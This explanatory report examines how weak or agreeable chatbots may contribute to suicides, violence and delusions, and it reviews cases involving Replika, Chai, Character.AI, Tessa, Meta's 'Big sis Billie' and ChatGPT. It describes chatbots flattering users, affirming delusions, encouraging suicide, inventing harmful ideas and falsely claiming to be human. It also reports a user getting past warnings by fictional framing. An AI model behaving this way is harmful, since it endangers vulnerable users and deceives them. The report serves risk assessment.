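# Severe harm from weak chatbots that only agree: how to assess it, and whether capability thresholds miss it

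## What harm through agreement is, and what makes a model weak

Since 2023, relatives, journalists and clinicians have connected long chatbot conversations with suicides, killings and delusions (fixed beliefs held despite contrary evidence). In some of these accounts, the chatbot agreed for weeks or months with someone who was suicidal, paranoid or losing touch with reality, and did nothing that takes much technical skill. It is unclear whether the agreement caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts from evidence published before December 2025, found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but noted that systematic studies were lacking.

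The way developers judge severe risk is poorly suited to such cases. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most advanced models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards before release. An assessor might rate a chatbot harmless because it cannot help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The same chatbot can still agree, every night for months, with a user who thinks that strangers are following him or that he would be better off dead.

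Tests aimed at mental health can miss this too. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that a user can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot ever giving an overtly unsafe reply, while most tests score one reply at the end of a short scripted exchange. Morrin, who works on psychosis at King's College London, draws on clinical observation and reported cases, so the argument shows how tests could miss harm but not how often they do.

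### How a chatbot comes to agree

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In pre-training, developers first adjust those numbers on an enormous body of writing until the predictions are good. To write a reply, the program picks a likely next word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. A chatbot uses this model to hold a conversation in alternating turns. At every turn, the model receives the whole conversation so far, together with any standing instructions (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Technological folie à deux*). The user's earlier messages therefore shape every later reply, and a false belief the user states in the morning is still part of the input that produces the answer that night.

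After pre-training, a model only continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer. Developers train it on examples of good conversations, then commonly have people rate its replies and train it to give replies like the highly rated ones. Raters tend to like being told they are right, so this feedback can teach the model to agree with people as well as to be polite and useful.

Researchers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of truth or the user's interest. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits a popular narrower definition to Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it gives responses that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) puts this in symbols. If the user claims *c*, the correct answer is *y\** and the model replies *y*, then sycophantic agreement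 occurs when *y* = *c* and *c* ≠ *y\**. For example, a model agrees sycophantically if it answers 5 when the user insists that 18 − 12 = 5. The paper treats exaggerated praise of the user separately, because a model can also flatter a user whose answer is correct.

The formula suits arithmetic but works much less well for a message such as "nobody would miss me", because there is no correct answer to check the reply against. It hardly applies to a plan. This is why the wider definition mentions the user's interest as well as the truth.

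The definition also has to avoid counting kindness as harm. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gave a cue, the reply shifted towards it, and sound judgement suffered as a result. Telling a suicidal person that their week sounds unbearable meets only the first two conditions, while telling them that their reasoning about death makes sense meets all three.

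Published figures do not always reflect this distinction. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, averaged across participants. But its definition of sycophancy includes restating what the user said to signal understanding, which any counsellor does and which made up 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. The 70% figure therefore does not measure how often the chatbots agreed with delusions. This report uses the narrower term "affirmation" for a reply that endorses what the user already believes, feels or plans, without adding new means or knowledge.

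One affirmation probably does little. Three features of chatbots turn single replies into a pattern.

Persistence is the tendency of a chatbot's replies to stay consistent with its own earlier ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separates three influences in delusional conversations: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. The last was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. If that result holds up, sycophancy alone doesn't fully explain these conversations, because a chatbot that has endorsed a false belief may keep endorsing it without further prompting from the user. Such exchanges can become a delusional spiral, in which confidence in a false belief grows as user and chatbot repeatedly reinforce each other.

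Memory carries the pattern from one conversation to the next. Some systems store facts about the user and add them to the model's input later. A persona is the character the chatbot plays, which may come from the developer's or the user's instructions, or develop gradually during the conversation. Memory and persona can substitute for each other. For example, one participant in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into conversation after conversation.

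Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or characters, usually have both features by design, but people also grow attached to general assistants that they first used for work. This attachment leads to relational influence, which is power over a person's beliefs or actions that comes from an ongoing, trusted exchange rather than from skill or information. Because memory and persona are often part of the surrounding product, an assessor who tests only the bare model may miss them.

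### Senses of "weak"

People call a chatbot weak for different reasons. It may run on a script or a small model, and so lose track of the conversation or miss what the user means. It may run on a model that was ordinary for its time. Or it may run on a very capable model that its maker has rated below the danger thresholds in the maker's own framework. Such a model can be the best on the market when it is released. In this last case, "weak" means only that the maker did not judge the model capable enough to add seriously to a small set of dangers, such as biological weapons.

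Evidence about one kind of weakness does not necessarily apply to another, partly because the failures differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that users of the companion chatbot Replika shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. In one, Replika asked what the user might do as a treat the next day, the user answered with a wish to die, and Replika replied with a cheerful line about enjoying the moment. Though worded as encouragement, the reply reads more like a stock phrase that would have followed any answer. A capable model that agrees with a paranoid user takes the details of the user's story and repeats them in a more coherent order. Better comprehension would probably have prevented the Replika reply, but it might make the capable model's reply more convincing.

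Agreement also doesn't rise or fall consistently with ability. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 real conversation histories from 18 harmed users to a range of models and had another model judge each new reply. This measures propensity, which is how often a model shows a behaviour, rather than whether it can. The small Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, and a far larger model in the same family had a substantially higher rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious, in 64.1% of replies, against 56.0% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Release date was no better a predictor. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

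Small models are not necessarily safe, because a model that seldom agrees may also seldom intervene. When the conversation history called for discouraging self-harm or violence, Qwen3.5-9B did so in 5.0% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 63.2%. The comparison is limited because the two Qwen models differ in architecture as well as size. In addition, no model's reply fed into the next turn, so the test measures only the next reply, not how a relationship develops. The test also covers only large language models, so its results don't apply to scripted bots.

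### What the chatbot did: four steps

"The chatbot encouraged him" can describe very different conduct. The four main possibilities are that the chatbot agreed with the user, elaborated the user's idea, supplied means or information, or introduced the idea itself.

In an invented case, a man who lives alone writes to a chatbot late at night that his sister has been moving things in his flat to make him doubt his memory. He has mentioned before that she has a key.

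| Step | What the chatbot did | Invented reply | Nearest role in Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agreed | "You're right to trust what you noticed." | Enabler |
| 2 | Elaborated the user's idea | "That would also explain why she never gave back the key." | No clear match |
| 3 | Supplied means or information | An explanation of how to follow her movements through her phone | Facilitator |
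| 4 | Introduced the idea | "Could your sister be moving them?", sent to a man who had written only that he keeps mislaying his glasses | Instigator |

Zhang and colleagues based the roles in the last column on who started the harmful behaviour in the Replika excerpts and how directly the chatbot took part. Their fourth role, the perpetrator, covers a chatbot that abuses the user, which is not harm through agreement. Their enabler role is broader than step 1 because it includes a chatbot that merely fails to object. An assessor should record failures to object separately from agreement, since the Qwen result shows that a model can leave a dangerous plan unchallenged without agreeing with it.

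Only step 1 is affirmation alone, and whether step 2 still counts as agreement is disputed. On one view it does, because the reply about the key uses only what the man had supplied, and any fluent model could produce it. On the other view, the reply gives the man a new reason for his suspicion, and giving people reasons is a kind of ability that a test of persuasion might detect. A workable rule is to ask whether the reply contains a claim, reason or consequence that the user had not put forward. By this rule, much of what the literature counts as sycophancy belongs in step 2. In the chat-log study, 37.5% of chatbot messages attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. In one example, the chatbot told a user that their insight was the basis for a multibillion-dollar business.

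Some messages are hard to classify under this rule. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a grader first thought that ChatGPT was reinforcing a delusion, then noticed on a closer reading that the elaborate wording kept repeating the same content. Another reply both redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in a single sentence. Morrin describes a test, Psychosis-bench, that makes a similar distinction by scoring whether a reply grounds, perpetuates or amplifies a delusion.

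Long conversations usually contain more than one step. In the 19 chat logs, chatbots constantly validated users, and they also encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Labeling such a log only "agreement" or only "information" would hide either those replies or the months of validation before them. An assessor needs to know the highest step the chatbot reached and roughly how much of the conversation was at each step. The steps rank the chatbot's contribution rather than the harm, so a thousand replies at step 1 may do more harm than one at step 3.

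### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

What a chatbot does is only part of the risk. The United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, in UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk* gives the common short form:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The scheme comes from the study of disasters such as floods and earthquakes, but it applies well to chatbots. The hazard is the source of possible harm, here a pattern of replies that affirms dangerous beliefs or plans. Exposure is how many people use the system and for how long. Vulnerability is anything that makes a user more likely to come to harm, such as psychosis, isolation or a suicidal crisis. Exposure is often used more loosely to include vulnerability, since it matters who the users are as well as how many there are. Capacity,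 which the short form of the scheme omits, would include a friend who notices that something is wrong or a clinician who asks about it.

Because risk is the product of these three terms, a mild hazard can still create a large risk if it reaches enough vulnerable people for long enough. A weak model with millions of devoted users can therefore carry more risk than a far more capable one that few people talk to. The product is a rough guide rather than a way to calculate risk, because the terms are not independent. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities and found that the hazard itself changed with the user. Grok models moved to an extreme, high-risk position when the simulated user was manic, while other chatbots stayed substantially lower. A single hazard score averaged over typical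 users would miss these differences between users.

Risk assessors generally work in a cycle. They identify risks, analyse them, compare them with what is acceptable and reduce them, and they keep someone answerable for the whole process. For harm through agreement, this means collecting and sorting incidents, checking the systems involved against existing thresholds, explaining how agreement causes harm, testing models over long conversations, measuring the effect on people and estimating how many are harmed. The assessor can then decide how much weight to give relational influence alongside capability, which safeguards to require, and what to monitor after release.

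## Collect the incidents: scripted bots and companion apps

For each incident, an assessor needs to know which system was involved, how long the contact lasted, what the chatbot wrote, what happened to the person and where the information comes from. The earliest cases involve scripted programs and companion chatbots whose makers disclosed little about the underlying models.

### ELIZA, 1966

The first chatbot, ELIZA, had no language model. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the mid-1960s to show that a program could hold a conversation in English. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that he had it play a psychotherapist who lets the patient lead, because that role didn't require knowledge of the world, which ELIZA lacked.

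*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow by hand. The program reads the user's sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a list of ranked keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" can be keywords. "Everybody" ranks higher because people who talk about everybody usually have someone particular in mind, and the program can then respond with a question about who that is. During the same scan, it swaps words such as "my" and "your".

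Next, the program tries the templates attached to the winning keyword until one fits. The template cuts the sentence into parts, and a second rule builds a reply out of them. For "It seems that you hate me", the two rules are:

template: (0 YOU 0 ME)

reply: (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

Each 0 stands for any number of words. The 3 stands for the third part of the sentence, here "hate", so the program prints "What makes you think I hate you". If the program finds no keyword, it prints a remark that suits almost anything, such as "I see", or returns to something the user typed earlier. The largest list Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords.

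ELIZA barely reaches the first step of the four-step scale (agreed, elaborated, supplied means, introduced the idea). It turns the user's words into questions and neither endorses nor objects to them. In the paper's sample conversation, a woman says the program doesn't argue with her, and it asks why she thinks so.

People still responded strongly to ELIZA. Some users were hard to convince that no human was replying. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that very short contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

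Weizenbaum used that phrase to describe people who credited a program with understanding and became emotionally involved with it. His account includes nobody who fell ill or came to harm, so it is only anecdotal evidence of attachment. Berry and Ciston (2024) compared drafts of the famous sample conversation and found that someone had tidied it before publication. They think it probably combines several conversations, though they accept that the secretary did use the program. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that a restoration of the original code reproduced the published exchange almost exactly, so the computer's half seems to be authentic. Attachment therefore does not require a capable model, but the evidence from ELIZA cannot establish whether severe harm requires one.

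### Jaswant Singh Chail and Replika, 2021

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. Three weeks earlier he had created a companion called Sarai on the app Replika. He pleaded guilty to three offences, so no jury considered the chatbot's part. But the judge heard psychiatric evidence over six days, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records his assessment of it.

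According to the BBC report by Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023), Chail joined Replika on 2 December and exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, which comes to over 200 a day. The sentencing remarks do not name the language model behind the app.

Most of the recorded replies belong to step 1. When Chail wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai answered "I'm impressed", according to Vice's report of the prosecutor's reading of the messages. It told him it did not think he was mad or delusional, and it reassured him when he asked about acting earlier than planned. But it also told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, it wrote that it would never let him die, and in the same conversation it agreed that they would be united in death.

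Sarai may have done more than agree. Chail wrote in his journal that Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle, which could be step 2 or step 3 depending on what he had already told it. One of the psychiatrists noted that Sarai was the first to suggest romantic role play, which is step 4 for the relationship but not for the attack.

Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he started talking to Sarai. Hilliard found that he had conceived it earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, about three weeks before he joined Replika. It is unclear whether the chatbot's replies strengthened his plan. Dr Brown, who was treating him at Broadmoor high-security hospital, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did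 not think Chail had been psychotic, but he agreed that the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. The judge made no finding on whether it had.

The judge did make two findings about the relationship. He found that by Christmas Chail had the delusional belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. He also found that Chail gave up the attack because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, which is what Chail had told the police in February 2022. If Chail was right about his own motives, the clearest sign in the case that the relationship influenced him is that he stopped because of a reply that disagreed with him.

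Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, and ordered him to stay in hospital until he had received the treatment he needed.

### The Belgian man and the Chai bot, 2023

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a father of two in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza, which was unrelated to Weizenbaum's program of the same name. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023) calls him Pierre and his widow Claire, and draws on a two-hour interview with her and on the chats.

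Eliza was the default character on the Chai app, which ran on a modified version of GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, so Eliza's model was weak in the ordinary sense. Thomas Rianlan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023) that it would be wrong to blame the original model, because Chai had tuned it to be "more emotional, fun and engaging". The company has also published research on training chatbots to keep users coming back.

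La Libre found that Eliza almost always took Pierre's side and never contradicted him, even as his fear about the climate became an obsession. According to Claire, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. The chatbot did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

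But Eliza did more than agree. When Pierre worried about his wife and children, it told him that they were dead. It also told him that he loved it more than his wife, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. Eliza introduced these claims itself, which puts them at step 4. In their last exchange, it reportedly asked him why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. The question gave him no means, and he already wished to die, but it goes past step 1 because it added pressure that had not come from him.

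Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw from time to time shared that view. But he was also under other pressures. His anxiety had begun about two years earlier, his doctorate had stalled, and he had cut himself off from his family. About a year before his death, well before he found the app, he went to an emergency department at Claire's urging, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him. Journalists at the Flemish public broadcaster knew of the death weeks before the newspaper published the story. They asked an intermediary whether he had earlier psychological problems or was on medication, got no answer, and decided not to interview Claire.

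People who have read the chats disagree about what they show. Mieke De Ketelaere, who teaches about AI at a Belgian business school and put the family in touch with the newspaper, suspected that someone was toying with Pierre. In an interview with Lovens (2023), *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, she pointed to the chats' exclamation marks and phrases such as "Work sucks". She had learned that developers on the platform could not type replies live, but believed that they could import human dialogue. Nobody has shown that anyone did so here, and a model tuned on casual conversation would produce such phrases anyway.

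After the death, Chai began showing a crisis message when users mentioned suicide. Vice tried the app and still got very harmful replies when it asked for them.

### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, many of them borrowed from films, games and books. The company trained its own models and did not publish their size. The three best-known cases come from lawsuits, so almost all accounts of what the characters wrote are allegations.

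Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, killed herself in November 2023. Her family's complaint describes months of conversation, chiefly with a chatbot based on Hero, a character in the video game *Omori*, in which she confided that she was thinking of suicide. The quoted replies are mostly sympathetic. The character told her not to think of such solutions and promised that they would work through it together. On the four-step scale this is step 1 at most, because the character affirmed her feelings and opposed her plan. The family objects that it kept her talking and never led her to anyone who could help. The complaint also says that other characters drew her into sexual conversations, often without prompting from her, a separate harm that belongs at step 4.

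Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on the app. According to his mother's lawsuit, he had become intensely attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and withdrawn from the people around him. In some of the published messages, the character told him not to talk about hurting himself. But the complaint also quotes a reply that dismissed a doubt he had raised about going through with it, which would be step 2. In their final conversation, the character asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love".

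Taken alone, that last message is an ordinary line from a romance. It is alarming only to a reader who knows that he had been talking about death, and a model that failed to take the earlier messages into account could easily have written it. The two earlier cases are similar. Sarai agreed that it and Chail would be united in death, and the Chai bot promised Pierre a shared life in paradise. In all three, a companion affirmed that it would be together with a user who connected being together with dying. Writing such a sentence takes no knowledge or skill. It would also pass a filter that looks only for encouragement of suicide, since it can do harm without mentioning suicide.

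The Texas lawsuit, filed in December 2024, concerns two children who survived. The parents of one, a 17-year-old autistic boy, allege that one character told him that self-harm felt good. They also allege that when he complained about limits on his screen time, another character wrote that it was not surprised when children killed their parents. If this is accurate, it is a clear example of step 4, because the chatbot was the one that brought up killing. The other child, an 11-year-old girl, was allegedly exposed to sexualised conversations, which again is not harm through agreement.

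No court decided whether these allegations were true, because the suits were settled before trial. In May 2025 a federal judge let the Florida case go ahead and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired the founders, agreed to settle with the families in Florida, Colorado and Texas on undisclosed terms.

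On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. News reports tended to put the lawsuits first, as in CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company blamed high development costs and had debts of more than $50 million. The company's statements give some support to both explanations. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) refers to legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, and a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, followed by possible liabilities from litigation. The bankruptcy therefore shows that lawsuits can be expensive for a company already short of money,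 but it is not evidence that the chatbots caused the deaths.

The app stayed online after the filing while the company looked for a buyer. Law360 reported that Disney had made an opening bid of $20 million. The company said it would wind the platform down if nobody offered to keep it running.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered Tessa to visitors to its website. In spring 2023, the charity announced it would close its human helpline. Psychologists had designed Tessa as a scripted prevention programme that led users through prepared exercises on body image. In a randomised trial with 700 women, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had found that this version reduced concern about weight and shape.

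In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, posted screenshots in which Tessa gave her advice on losing weight and counting calories. A psychologist who tried the chatbot got similar answers. The charity took Tessa down within days. Cass, the company that ran the software, later said it had added generative AI to the system, so users were no longer getting only the replies the psychologists had written and tested.

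Tessa belongs at step 3 because it supplied information, and arguably at step 4 where the user had not asked about losing weight. It is hardly a case of relational influence, since the exchanges were brief and Tessa did not pose as a friend. Nobody has reported a death or hospital admission because of it. It is useful mainly as a comparison, because its advice was the kind any slimming magazine prints and was dangerous only because of who was likely to read it. The trial also gave no assurance about the system after the company changed it.

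### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie", 2025

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey who had never fully recovered his mental focus after a stroke and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he set out at night to catch a train to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. He believed she was a young woman who was expecting him. He fell on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the full transcript of his chats. The report does not identify the underlying model.

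The whole conversation is about a thousand words long, less than many users of companion apps write in an evening. It began when Wongbandue typed a single letter, apparently by mistake. The chatbot flirted with him from then on, though he never asked for romance, and told him its feelings went beyond sisterly love. He suggested they wait and meet first. It offered to visit him, and when he said he would rather come to it, it gave him a street address and a door code. He asked several times whether it was real, and it said it was.

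His daughter thought Billie was telling him what he wanted to hear. She was fine with that, but thought the lie was what mattered. The transcript supports her view. He proposed very little, so the chatbot had little to agree with. It introduced the romance and the idea of meeting (step 4), supplied a place to go (step 3), and lied about what it was when he was confused and asked directly. A test for sycophancy might have missed all of this. A warning that messages came from AI appeared at the top of the chat, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen, and there was a blue tick beside the character's name.

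Reuters also found that Meta's internal rules did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or proposing to meet them. Four months after Wongbandue's death, a reporter talked to Billie and other Meta characters, and they still suggested meeting in person without prompting and insisted that they were real. This shows that the replies to Wongbandue were not a one-off. Meta declined to comment on his death.

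### What each kind of evidence can establish

The cases differ widely in who has read the conversations and in whether anybody independent has examined the link to the harm.

| Case | Highest step on record | Who has examined the conversation | Who has tested the link to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chail, Replika | 1, possibly 2 or 3 | Prosecutors, psychiatrists and a judge | A judge, for sentencing only |
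| "Pierre", Chai | 4 | La Libre and an outside expert | Nobody |
| Peralta, Character.AI | 1 on suicide (alleged) | The parties to the lawsuit | Nobody, since the case settled |
| Setzer, Character.AI | 2 (alleged) | The parties and some journalists | Nobody, since the case settled |
| Texas family, Character.AI | 4 (alleged) | The parties to the lawsuit | Nobody, since the case settled |
| Tessa | 3, arguably 4 | Users who posted screenshots | Nobody, and no specific injury is known |
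| Wongbandue, Meta | 4 | Reuters | Nobody |

Court findings are the firmest evidence here because each side could challenge what the judge relied on. But a court answers only the question before it, and Hilliard had to decide how responsible Chail was for his own acts. Replika's maker was not on trial, so nobody had much reason to argue about how much Sarai's replies had contributed to them.

Complaints are much weaker evidence, because each gives one side's account and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to include. A complaint can still be useful to an assessor, since it commits the family to dates and quotations that the company can check against its own records. When a case settles, the public doesn't learn the result of that check.

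A chat log shows who wrote what, and in which order. The order matters because it separates step 1 from step 4. A log can't show whether the user believed the reply, or what else was happening in his life that day. Excerpts are riskier still, because someone who has read only "I'm impressed" will have a very different idea of Sarai from someone who has also read that Sarai told Chail his purpose was to live.

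The reliability of a press report depends on what the reporter saw. La Libre and Reuters read the conversations, while many later articles on the Belgian case repeated La Libre and introduced or passed on mistakes. GPT-J and ChatGPT come from different organisations, but La Libre itself referred to ChatGPT technology, and The Brussels Times named ChatGPT in its headline and GPT-J in its text. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's international incident monitor, *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), names both and describes the death as a direct result of the chatbot's use, which no investigation has established. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, files seven reports under this one death, so anyone counting articles would count seven incidents instead of one.

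Better evidence on each case would still leave a skewed sample. A death enters the record only if relatives find the conversations, believe that they mattered and take them to a reporter or a lawyer. This leaves out people whose families never looked at their phones. It also leaves out people whom a chatbot calmed down; Chail's surrender is on record only because he had already broken into Windsor Castle. Reporters and lawyers also prefer cases with a young victim or a shocking message, so the known conversations are probably more extreme than the typical harmful one.

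The cases therefore can't give a rate of harm, or even show reliably what a typical harmful conversation looks like. Chai said in 2023 that it had five million users, and some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes to them. The conversations are more useful as test material. An assessor can check whether a companion still tells a confused user that it is human, or still promises someone who has been talking about death that they will be together forever.

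## Collect the incidents: general assistants

People have also been harmed while using general assistants that they first opened for homework, email or a spreadsheet. Most of the known cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was one of the most capable chat models of its time, far more capable than the model behind the Chai app. It was weak only in the sense that OpenAI rated its danger below the level that would have blocked its release under the company's own framework. These cases can help show whether an assistant that passed its maker's checks did harm by agreeing, but they can't show that a less capable model would have done the same.

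### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams, 2025

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead in the house they shared. Soelberg, a former technology worker, had killed his mother and then himself, according to the police account in Fortune (2025). He had come to believe that she was spying on him and trying to poison him.

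Police reports going back to late 2018, long before Soelberg used a chatbot, describe heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts. In October 2024 he began posting videos that compared chatbots, and he came to regard ChatGPT, which he called Bobby, as his best friend. He expected to meet it again in the afterlife, much as Chail and the Belgian man expected to be united with their chatbot companions.

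Soelberg posted many of his conversations on YouTube and Instagram, so outsiders could read them without relying on a relative or a lawyer. Some of ChatGPT's replies agreed with him, which is step 1 of the four-step scale. It assured him that he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero". Other replies elaborated his ideas, which is step 2. When he suggested that new packaging on a bottle of vodka meant someone was trying to poison him, ChatGPT answered that it fitted a covert attempt on his life. When he asked it to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it said it had found symbols representing his mother and a demon. It also suggested a way to test whether his mother was a spy, which is arguably step 4, although he already suspected her.

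The published chats contain no discussion of Soelberg killing Adams or himself. But Soelberg chose what to post, and Adams's estate says that OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Soelberg's estate alleges in a separate suit that ChatGPT told him he had computer chips in his brain and that friends were trying to kill him. Such replies would be step 4 if he had not raised the ideas first, but the press accounts don't make clear whether he did.

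OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the court filings and was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. It also told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the chats the newspaper could see, ChatGPT had suggested he contact emergency services because he thought he had been poisoned. A count of referrals to help would include that reply, even though the reply treats his delusion as true.

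### Adam Raine, 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In their complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, they allege that ChatGPT was designed to "continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed" and did so.

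The replies Raine's parents describe cover the whole scale. They allege that ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that life was meaningless (step 1) and told him that he did not owe them his survival, a reason he had not put forward himself (step 2). They also allege that from January 2025 it gave him information about methods and later offered to help write a note (both step 3). Raine's case therefore involves more than affirmation, although news reports often present it as the leading example of a chatbot that agreed too much.

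In one exchange in the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign for his family to find, so that someone would try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to, and offered their conversation as the place where he would be seen. This reply might well pass a test for sycophancy because it opposes what Adam proposed. But if the account is accurate, it is a strong example of relational influence. ChatGPT had by then become his "confidant and therapist", according to the complaint as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and its advice discouraged him from alerting the people best placed to help him.

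OpenAI responded to the suit in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had broken its terms of use, and that he had got past warnings by pretending to write about a character.

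The figure of 100 referrals is consistent with the family's account, since the parents accept that ChatGPT repeatedly advised Adam to seek help. They complain that it also discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages while the conversations continued. To weigh the referrals, an assessor would need to know when ChatGPT made each one and what it wrote next. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over a long conversation.

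OpenAI's other points concern what caused the death. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT was decisive. If he also had the same information about methods from other sources, getting it from ChatGPT probably mattered less than the complaint implies. But that argument does little to rule out harm from months of replies from a chatbot he trusted, because a website that lists facts doesn't build that kind of relationship. Adam also died before OpenAI released the unusually agreeable version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in late April 2025, so that version can't explain the case.

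### Christian Faith Madison, 2025

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she had started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for email and expenses. Her family alleges that GPT-4o then fed religious delusions in which she had a special role. It told her she was not delusional but "prophetic", and before she died it described her death as surrender rather than suicide.

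The first part of that answer is step 1 if she had already asked whether she was a prophet. The second part is step 2, because it gives death a new meaning that makes it easier to accept. In the published accounts, no one alleges that ChatGPT told her how to die. Of the deaths linked to general assistants, hers is among those that come closest to involving affirmation alone.

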